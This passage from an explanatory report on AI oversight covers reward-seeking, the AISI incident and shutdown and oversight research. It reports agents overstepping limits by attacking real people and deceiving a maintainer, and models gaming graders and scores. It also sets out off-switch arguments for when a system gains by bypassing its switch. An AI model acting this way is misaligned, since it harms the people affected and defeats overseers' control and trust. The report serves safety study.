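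Attempts to find such effects in openly available models have had mixed results. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that early attempts to produce reward hacking by training small Qwen models also failed. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount of training, the kind of tasks or the model's ability, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

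### Why more varied training may not help

When a model learns the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks, developers usually train it on a wider set, where acting on that lesson is no longer rewarded. This may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will also score well on the new tasks.

More varied training could even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

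Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts at one kind of task. A trick that suits this task can earn a reward in all of them. If the company instead spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick helps in only 100 attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader checks can still help in all 10,000. Training therefore has far more chances to strengthen this general habit than any single trick. A sincere effort to do what the developers want also helps in every task, so variety alone does not favor one over the other. Working out what the grader checks has the advantage where graders reward something the developers did not intend.

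*Physics of RL*, an earlier paper, reached a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model. Even if a system rarely reasons about reward at the start, sufficiently varied training can make that reasoning dominate by the end. Real training may include pressures that the mathematical model leaves out.

### Better graders and independent checks

Some evidence supports the view that companies can contain these problems. The robot hand stopped fooling its judges once they could see depth, Cursor removed both of Composer's tricks by changing how it calculated rewards, and OpenAI replaced the flattering model within days. In each case, people fixed a specific fault and the system remained useful.

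Finding repairs is also starting to take less human work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. The best methods significantly reduced each fault while largely preserving the models' abilities, and they also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not trained for. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

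The researchers chose these faults partly because they all had good public tests. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy until after its update failed, so an agent told to improve the company's test results would have had no reason to reduce sycophancy.

Training can also reward good conduct directly, instead of removing faults one at a time. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The models also improved on subjects outside the training, and the benefits persisted when people tried to undermine them. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with one open model but found much weaker effects in others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

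Another partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed. If the model then takes the shortcut, it is following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to defy its developers for a reward. Højmark and colleagues note that the technique can reduce the harm but may still leave unwanted behaviour in other situations.

The most useful precaution is probably to keep some checks separate from the rewards. If the company in the invented example had set aside a few reports, had specialists repeat the experiments behind them, and never used the results in training, it would have seen the share of unsupported conclusions rise along with its raters' approval. Such checks are slow and expensive, but a few can reveal a common fault. They lose their value if the company trains on them or keeps adjusting its training until the results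 look good.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that their test could serve as an early warning during training. A sudden increase in how closely a model follows its grader might mean that the grader has begun to reward something the developers do not want. They have not yet shown that the test works in a live training run, and they doubt it will keep working once models are capable enough to notice that someone has planted their beliefs.

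## Stopping a learner and undoing what it has learned

A warning that a system has begun to learn the wrong thing is useful only if somebody can act on it. To meet the condition of reversal, a supervisor has to stop the system before the damage is permanent, do so without teaching it something undesirable, and then remove what it wrongly learned. A security incident in July 2026 gives unusually exact evidence about the timing.

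### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran 122 trials in which agents built on seven models tried to solve security challenges on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of these trials went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used deception to get it approved. One of the project's human maintainers recognised the problem and refused.

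AISI made the conditions more permissive than in ordinary use. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some runs without this fault too. AISI found no resulting harm and cannot yet say how likely such conduct is under other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs under these conditions, or about 21%.

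The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Responding in a minute instead of an hour would have made almost no difference, because the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone knew there was a reason to stop them.

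Wiener saw this weakness in the off switch in 1960. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI (2026) reported in October that it had since strengthened its monitoring and its isolation of test systems, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

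Detection can take much longer than three days. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. To look for others, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. The review found nothing else as severe.

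The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that human reviewers who must approve a change before it takes effect can stop an agent that its own supervisors are not watching. But the maintainer did not work for AISI and had never agreed to supervise its agents. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

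Ending a run also does not undo its effects. One agent had posted public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, where this happened, to remove what the agents had left behind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that work on websites, reports a similar problem in harmless tasks, where an agent interrupted late has to correct what it has already done as well as follow the new instruction. Large models handled late interruptions well because they could reuse their earlier progress, while smaller models did worse the later the interruption came.

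### When a stop becomes a lesson

If a system learns from everything that happens to it, it can also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average value of outdoor work falls to

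0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner considers the outdoor work more important and only wanted to keep the robot dry. A more capable learner might discover that disabling the stop button also solves the problem.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if this distortion disappears with time. Even after many interruptions, the agent's own choices must approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Their method treats a stop as temporarily replacing the agent's actions. If the stop instead appeared to the agent as an event in the world, like a flat battery, any good learner would take it into account.

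Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every action, they move the entry for that action towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** the reward just received + γ × the value of the best action available next
- **Sarsa:** the reward just received + γ × the value of the action the agent actually takes next

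Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 1 and only the current trip counts. Going outside earns nothing in itself, carrying a box is worth 1, and standing still after a stop is worth 0. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1 whatever the weather, because carrying a box is still the best action from there. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, which averages 0.5. If sorting is worth 0.6, the robot will go outside under Q-learning but stay in under Sarsa.

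Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by having its update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

These proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so stop commands cannot always work at first. The chance that one works must rise gradually towards 1. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, this chance is 1 − 1/ln t after t steps, so about 7% of commands would still fail after a million steps. Designers can choose constants that make early stops more reliable, but the agent then explores more slowly wherever people tend to stop it. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so they do not cover irreversible mistakes, which are the main reason to want a dependable stop command.

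Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not need a table of values, can easily acquire this property. Developers now train language models mostly with such methods. Discarding every interrupted attempt from the training data is unsafe because the remaining attempts misrepresent the task. When Cursor discarded training examples that contained broken tool calls, its coding model learned to make such calls on purpose.

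A supervisor may not always want the system to ignore stops when it learns. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the right reward, so a stop contains no information about how the agent should behave. That is true when the reason for the stop is rain. But if a supervisor stops the research agent because it has taken over another team's machines, the agent ought to learn from it. Somebody therefore has to record the reason for each stop, which a person pressing a button in a hurry may not do.

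An agent can perform badly after a stop even if its learning is undisturbed. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examined drone-flying agents that keep an internal summary of recent events. When a supervisor took control for a while, the summary became less useful for the task. After the agents got control back, they flew worse and were more likely to crash. Three modified designs coped better with interruptions and flew just as well without them. Supervisors should probably keep watching an agent for some time after restarting it.

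### Why a system might accept the switch

A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead asked when a system would have an incentive to let people stop it because of what it would learn from the stop.

In their game, a robot is considering an action with value u to a human. The robot does not know u, which may be negative. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the two options compare as follows, where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible:

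- **Deferring to the human:** E[max(u, 0)]
- **Deciding alone:** max(E[u], 0)

A robot that defers to a human never does worse than one that decides alone. A robot deciding alone has to accept or reject an action based on its average outcome, while a human can reject it in just those cases where it would do harm.

Suppose u is +1 with a chance of 90% and −2 with a chance of 10%. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.9. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

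0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × e = 0.9 − 1.1e

This is more than 0.7 only if e is below 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. Above that rate, a robot whose only objective is to benefit the human does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

The two kinds of error have different effects, so a robot can have a reason to keep a supervisor who gives it very little protection. The testers in Anthropic's permission study approved 86% of dangerous commands. The robot in this example should still defer to someone that lax if they wrongly stop fewer than about 3% of good actions, but the benefit would be at most 0.03, compared with 0.2 from a perfect human.

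A robot has less reason to defer to a human as it learns and becomes more confident about what the human wants. If its estimate of the chance of a bad outcome falls from 10% to 1%, the highest human error rate at which it should still defer falls from 18% to about 2%. This does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, but if it is mistaken, the robot stops deferring when it most needs correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so keeping the robot permanently unsure is not a good solution either.

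The result depends on the strong assumption that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the human and knows that it is unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building a system with this aim is a difficult open problem. The late version of o3 that followed its grader's supposed wishes did not have this aim. A model that seeks reward has a reason to accept being stopped only if accepting it leads to more reward.

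In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A research agent on the web has many other sources. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the robot and the human may each see only part of the situation, a robot that sees everything the human sees has no reason to defer. This case may be common, since an agent that has run a hundred experiments overnight usually knows much more about them than its supervisor does. In the same game, even giving the human more information can make the robot defer less.

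Other researchers want to make acceptance of the switch part of the system's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes penalising any first move that permanently removes later options. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an unorthodox alternative: giving the system the primary goal of being shut down. It would then have no reason to resist, but its designers would have to ensure that it did not pursue shutdown by destructive means, or first launch other powerful systems to make sure it succeeded. All these proposals require developers to give a system the goals they intend, which current training does not do reliably.

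### Deleting, restoring and unlearning

After stopping a system, the supervisor still has to remove what it learned. The three main ways to do this differ in how much they remove.

| Method | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a memory | One stored note | Copies, later notes that relied on it, and weights trained on its results |
| Restoring an earlier version | Everything learned since that version | Faults that were already present in the saved copy |
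| Unlearning from the weights | Some of the model's use of selected knowledge | Suppressed knowledge that later training can bring back |

Deleting a note is the simplest way to undo what an agent has learned from it. If nobody has trained a model on the results, removing every note returns the agent to its original state, because its weights have not changed. Correcting a note is less dependable. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied recovered only part of its lost caution when they told it to treat its memories as mere references.

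AISI's follow-up to the July incident shows that a correction can have little effect. Models on long tasks regularly write a summary of their progress and continue from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case in a simulation and edited this summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

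After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking in every replay they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. A supervisor who corrected an agent's notes and then asked whether it understood could therefore get a reassuring answer even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

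Järviniemi and colleagues note that people would usually give such an order in the prompt, where it might work better. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked after stating that doing so would cause harm. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, did much better, but perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

Restoring an earlier version is more thorough, because it brings back the exact weights the system had before. OpenAI did this with the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. But the system also loses everything useful it has learned since. To lose as little as possible, the supervisor needs to find the last version without the fault. If the fault persists once it appears, the supervisor can find that version among 100 in about seven tests, by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range. This requires a test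 that reveals the fault, and OpenAI had no such test for flattery.

Rolling back a model also requires the company to have kept a good copy. A coding model that gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's can, would go through about 1,000 versions in seven months, the time between Anthropic's January incident and its discovery. A company that keeps only a few weeks of old versions couldn't go back that far. And if somebody planted a backdoor in the original training data, every saved version may contain it.

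The most complete remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the bad material, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning aims to get the same result cheaply by changing the trained model's weights. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the material, even when someone tries to teach it that material again.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that current methods fall well short of removing what a model has learned. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, a little further training on a subject usually restored suppressed knowledge, but not knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data from the start. The suppressed knowledge had apparently stayed in the weights, undetected by ordinary tests. A supervisor can check for this by training the model on the subject again and comparing its learning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

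This may not matter much for a model that its developers will never train again. But a system that keeps learning is trained further, and even unrelated training undid one of the methods, so the system could recover the knowledge without anyone trying to restore it.

Results from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers in 2026 suggest that unwanted behaviour is somewhat easier to reduce than unwanted knowledge. But those agents reduced faults without removing them, and worked only on faults that already had good tests. On this evidence, a supervisor should treat unlearning as a way to lower risk and prefer restoring a clean version when one exists.

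### Knowledge that has left the system

None of these methods helps once the knowledge has spread to people or other systems. Spreading knowledge is normally the purpose of research, since a result that stays inside the model that found it is of no use to anyone, but it becomes a problem when the result is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case where such a result could do little harm. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is authentic, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard when Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of breaking a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38,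 a factor of about 67 million, but larger keys remain impractical to break.

The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project. The company told HAWK's designers in June, before it published the attack.

Nobody could undo the discovery, but the designers could still change the scheme before anyone depended on it. HAWK was experimental, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains, and no working system used it. Doubling the size of its keys would restore the intended security but remove many of the scheme's advantages. Undoing the effects of such a discovery means repairing whatever it puts at risk. Destroying every copy of the attack would probably have helped little, since the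 same model might have found it again for a similar price.

A more serious case followed within months. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a bug fix would not remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the new US standards for resisting quantum computers do not have these weaknesses.

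The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including the ones they use internally, so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are necessary because keeping the findings secret offers little protection if a customer can ask a similar model to rediscover them.

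Secrecy can at best gain time. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the two companies cite, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this view. If others are likely to find them too, defenders are better off learning of them early. A supervisor who forbade the research would have left the weaknesses in place and the defenders unaware of them.

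The argument is weaker as a guide to how fast to go. Finding a flaw early helps defenders only if they can replace the flawed system before someone else exploits it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography by years, but still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Many other organisations have less money and expertise. If AI finds weaknesses faster than people can replace the affected systems, there will be more known but unrepaired weaknesses to keep secret.

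Replacing a weak encryption standard protects later messages, but not those an adversary has already copied. The adversary can store them until a way to read them becomes available.

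## Using AI systems to help the supervisor

Supervisors cannot recall a dangerous result once it has spread, so someone has to judge it before it leaves the system. People often lack the time or knowledge to do that alone. The main response to this problem is that AI can help supervisors as well as create more work for them. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let limited or weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable systems.

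In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described a way to test such methods, called sandwiching, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts work with a model and try to match the performance of experts. Researchers then use the experts' answers to check whether the model's help worked.

### From a single critic to a debate

The simplest kind of help is a critique. One model produces an answer, another looks for faults in it, and a person reads both. If the hypothetical research agent reports that skipping duplicate removal does no harm, a critic might point out that the agent's sample contained almost no duplicates. The supervisor can check this by counting the duplicates, which is much easier than spotting the problem without help.

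AI critics already catch mistakes that people miss. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs. But critics also invent faults, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out. A supervisor who has to investigate many false alarms may stop reading the critics' reports.

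In a debate, the other side can answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers while a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. A debate about the agent's report might go like this:

1. The first debater argues that removing duplicates is unnecessary, because accuracy did not fall in about a hundred runs without it.
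2. The second argues that the sample contained almost no duplicates, so the runs could not have revealed any harm.
3. The first replies that the sample came from the company's own data and is therefore typical of what the company uses.
4. The second replies that the next job will use web pages, and suggests counting the duplicates among 1,000 of them.
5. The judge counts 300 duplicates, compared with two in a sample of the same size from the experiment, and decides for the second debater.

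The judge does not need to know how to train a language model, because the debaters have narrowed their dispute to a number that anyone can check. Each debater gains by attacking the weakest point in the other's case. Supporters of debate expect this to favour the truth because they assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

That assumption fails if neither debater thinks about the sample, because the judge then never hears about it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems might also cooperate to deceive the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that a debate may grow too long for a person to follow, and that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's reasoning.

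### Does debate help the judge?

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but helped less when the judge could see the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from quoting evidence. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate in 2024 without hiding information from the judges, they found weaker and less consistent benefits.

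*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes that no such aircraft ever flew will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the judges started with a false general belief like this. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

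After the debate, 57.6% of judges chose the correct statement, up from 41.3% before it. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. Judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement is encouraging, but only 53 of the 92 judges were right in the end, too few to distinguish the final score from the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the rise may also come from judges who guessed wrong at first and then guessed again, since the group started below 50%. Debate was more useful when the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

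Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that companies can safely replace the human judge with a weaker model.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic helped in three pairs, raising a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7–16 points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a company might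 get most of the benefit from one critique. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but a company can measure whether its own critic and judge meet both conditions before relying on the critic.

### Training models to win debates

Debate can also provide the reward in training, where a learning system has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer, and the share that were favourable became the solver's reward. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

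Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% instead of 72.6%) and then stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers produced a peak accuracy of 77.3%.

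The stability matters more than the two extra points. A company that doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it may keep training long after its model has begun to deceive the judge.

The critic also learned to trick the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers' limit of 150 words prevented this, but it could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

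### Dividing the work

Another approach, task decomposition, breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people or AI systems can answer separately. For the agent's report, these might be how many duplicates the sample contained, how many the next collection contains, and whether the runs measured accuracy properly. A supervisor could check each answer without understanding the whole experiment, but would learn about the duplicates in the sample only if someone had included that question.

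Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that the benefit of dividing a question depends on what the parts cover. They had GPT-5-mini divide questions on which it was unsure, answer the parts, and pass the most doubtful parts to people. This raised human accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception, where the parts apparently covered the subject of each conversation but not whether a participant was being deceptive.

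Supervisors can also assign each judgment to people or to an AI system, depending on which is more likely to be right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had an AI system and groups of people judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the people's majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

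Giving people the evidence the AI had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. When the researchers also showed them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their performance worse.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, also found greater benefits when the two handled different parts of a task. But it found that AI explanations were associated with larger improvements, which seems to contradict Jain and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because a generally accurate AI can raise people's average scores by persuading them to adopt its answers, while making them less likely to notice when it is wrong, which is what a supervisor is there to do.

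### Weak teachers and strong students

Unlike critique, debate and decomposition, which are meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts, weak-to-strong training is meant to get good results from verdicts that remain flawed. A weak model, standing in for the human supervisor, labels examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will use what it already knows to learn the task the labels were meant to teach, without copying the weak model's mistakes.

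Burns and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between teacher and student they recover:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct answers scores 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 97%.

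Those two percentages come from an Anthropic experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues published in April 2026 as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

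The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks that they had not used to develop it, but another method failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they applied the method badly, but also note that the agents tended to exploit features of particular models and data.

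The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On coding tasks, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which let them avoid the problem of learning from a weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up research into overseeing AI, at least where a score measures success. It also shows why people have to test the results on tasks the agents have never seen. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to verify if developers reward only the score.

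### When the gap in ability grows

A weak overseer may cope with a slightly stronger system but not with a much stronger one. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows, using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The chance that an overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of games, and one rated 400 points lower about 9%.

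The researchers had models play four games against each other and compared their skill at each with a general rating based on how people rank chatbots' answers. Skill at a game may rise faster or slower than general ability, so a general gap of 400 points does not always mean a 9% chance of success.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side that is right | 51.7% |
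| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The way ratings changed with capability is better evidence for debate, since more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at misleading a judge.

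The estimates already include nested oversight, a method intended to bridge large gaps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time have only a 51% chance of all working. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

These estimates come from simple text games in which models followed instructions to misbehave and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, so the results are not forecasts for real companies.

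### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics is the best example of a field where results can be easy to check, because the checker can be much less capable than the system that found the result. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, existed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

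A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or who wrote it. A sign error, like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw other mathematical manuscripts that month, would make the proof fail the check.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "a − b is never negative" is therefore true for natural numbers in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them. If a company rewards a model for proofs that pass and also lets it write the statements, the model may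 learn to write statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.

People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, check which axioms the proof uses, and decide whether the result matters. This still takes expertise, but usually far less time than checking a long proof.

Biology has no equivalent of the kernel that checks mathematical proofs. Software can check the calculations in a drug trial, but finding out whether the drug works requires treating patients and waiting for the results.

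Claims about society and policy are harder still to judge, because experts may disagree about what counts as good evidence. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists assessed 280 runs of an AI research system without knowing which version had produced each output. Their agreement averaged 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two experts each reject half of the outputs, a kappa of 0.67 means they disagree on about one in six. The experts in the study were judging whether the research was sound, which is easier than judging whether a policy based on it would work.

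Rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning also depends on being able to check the work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method works well in mathematics, where people or software can check each step, but that much open-ended work by agents lacks answers that can be checked this way. According to the paper, it is too early to rank the method against debate and other kinds of AI help for such work.

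### Who checks the overseer?

Outside mathematics, the checker is often another AI system, so critics can object that AI help is circular. People who cannot judge an AI's work without help may be equally unable to judge the helper. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor and can also be deceived.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which an AI system wrote a critique of a research paper, checked the critique and found no faults in it, and gave the paper a rating of 8. Four people who worked from the same critique gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One example proves little, but the critique may have made the four people's judgements less independent by directing them all to the same problems.

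Using different models to check for errors helps less when the models share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. But if half of the errors each one misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% get past both, and adding a third checker with the same blind spot reduces this only to about 5.0%. Models from different companies may share blind spots because they often learn from much of the same text.

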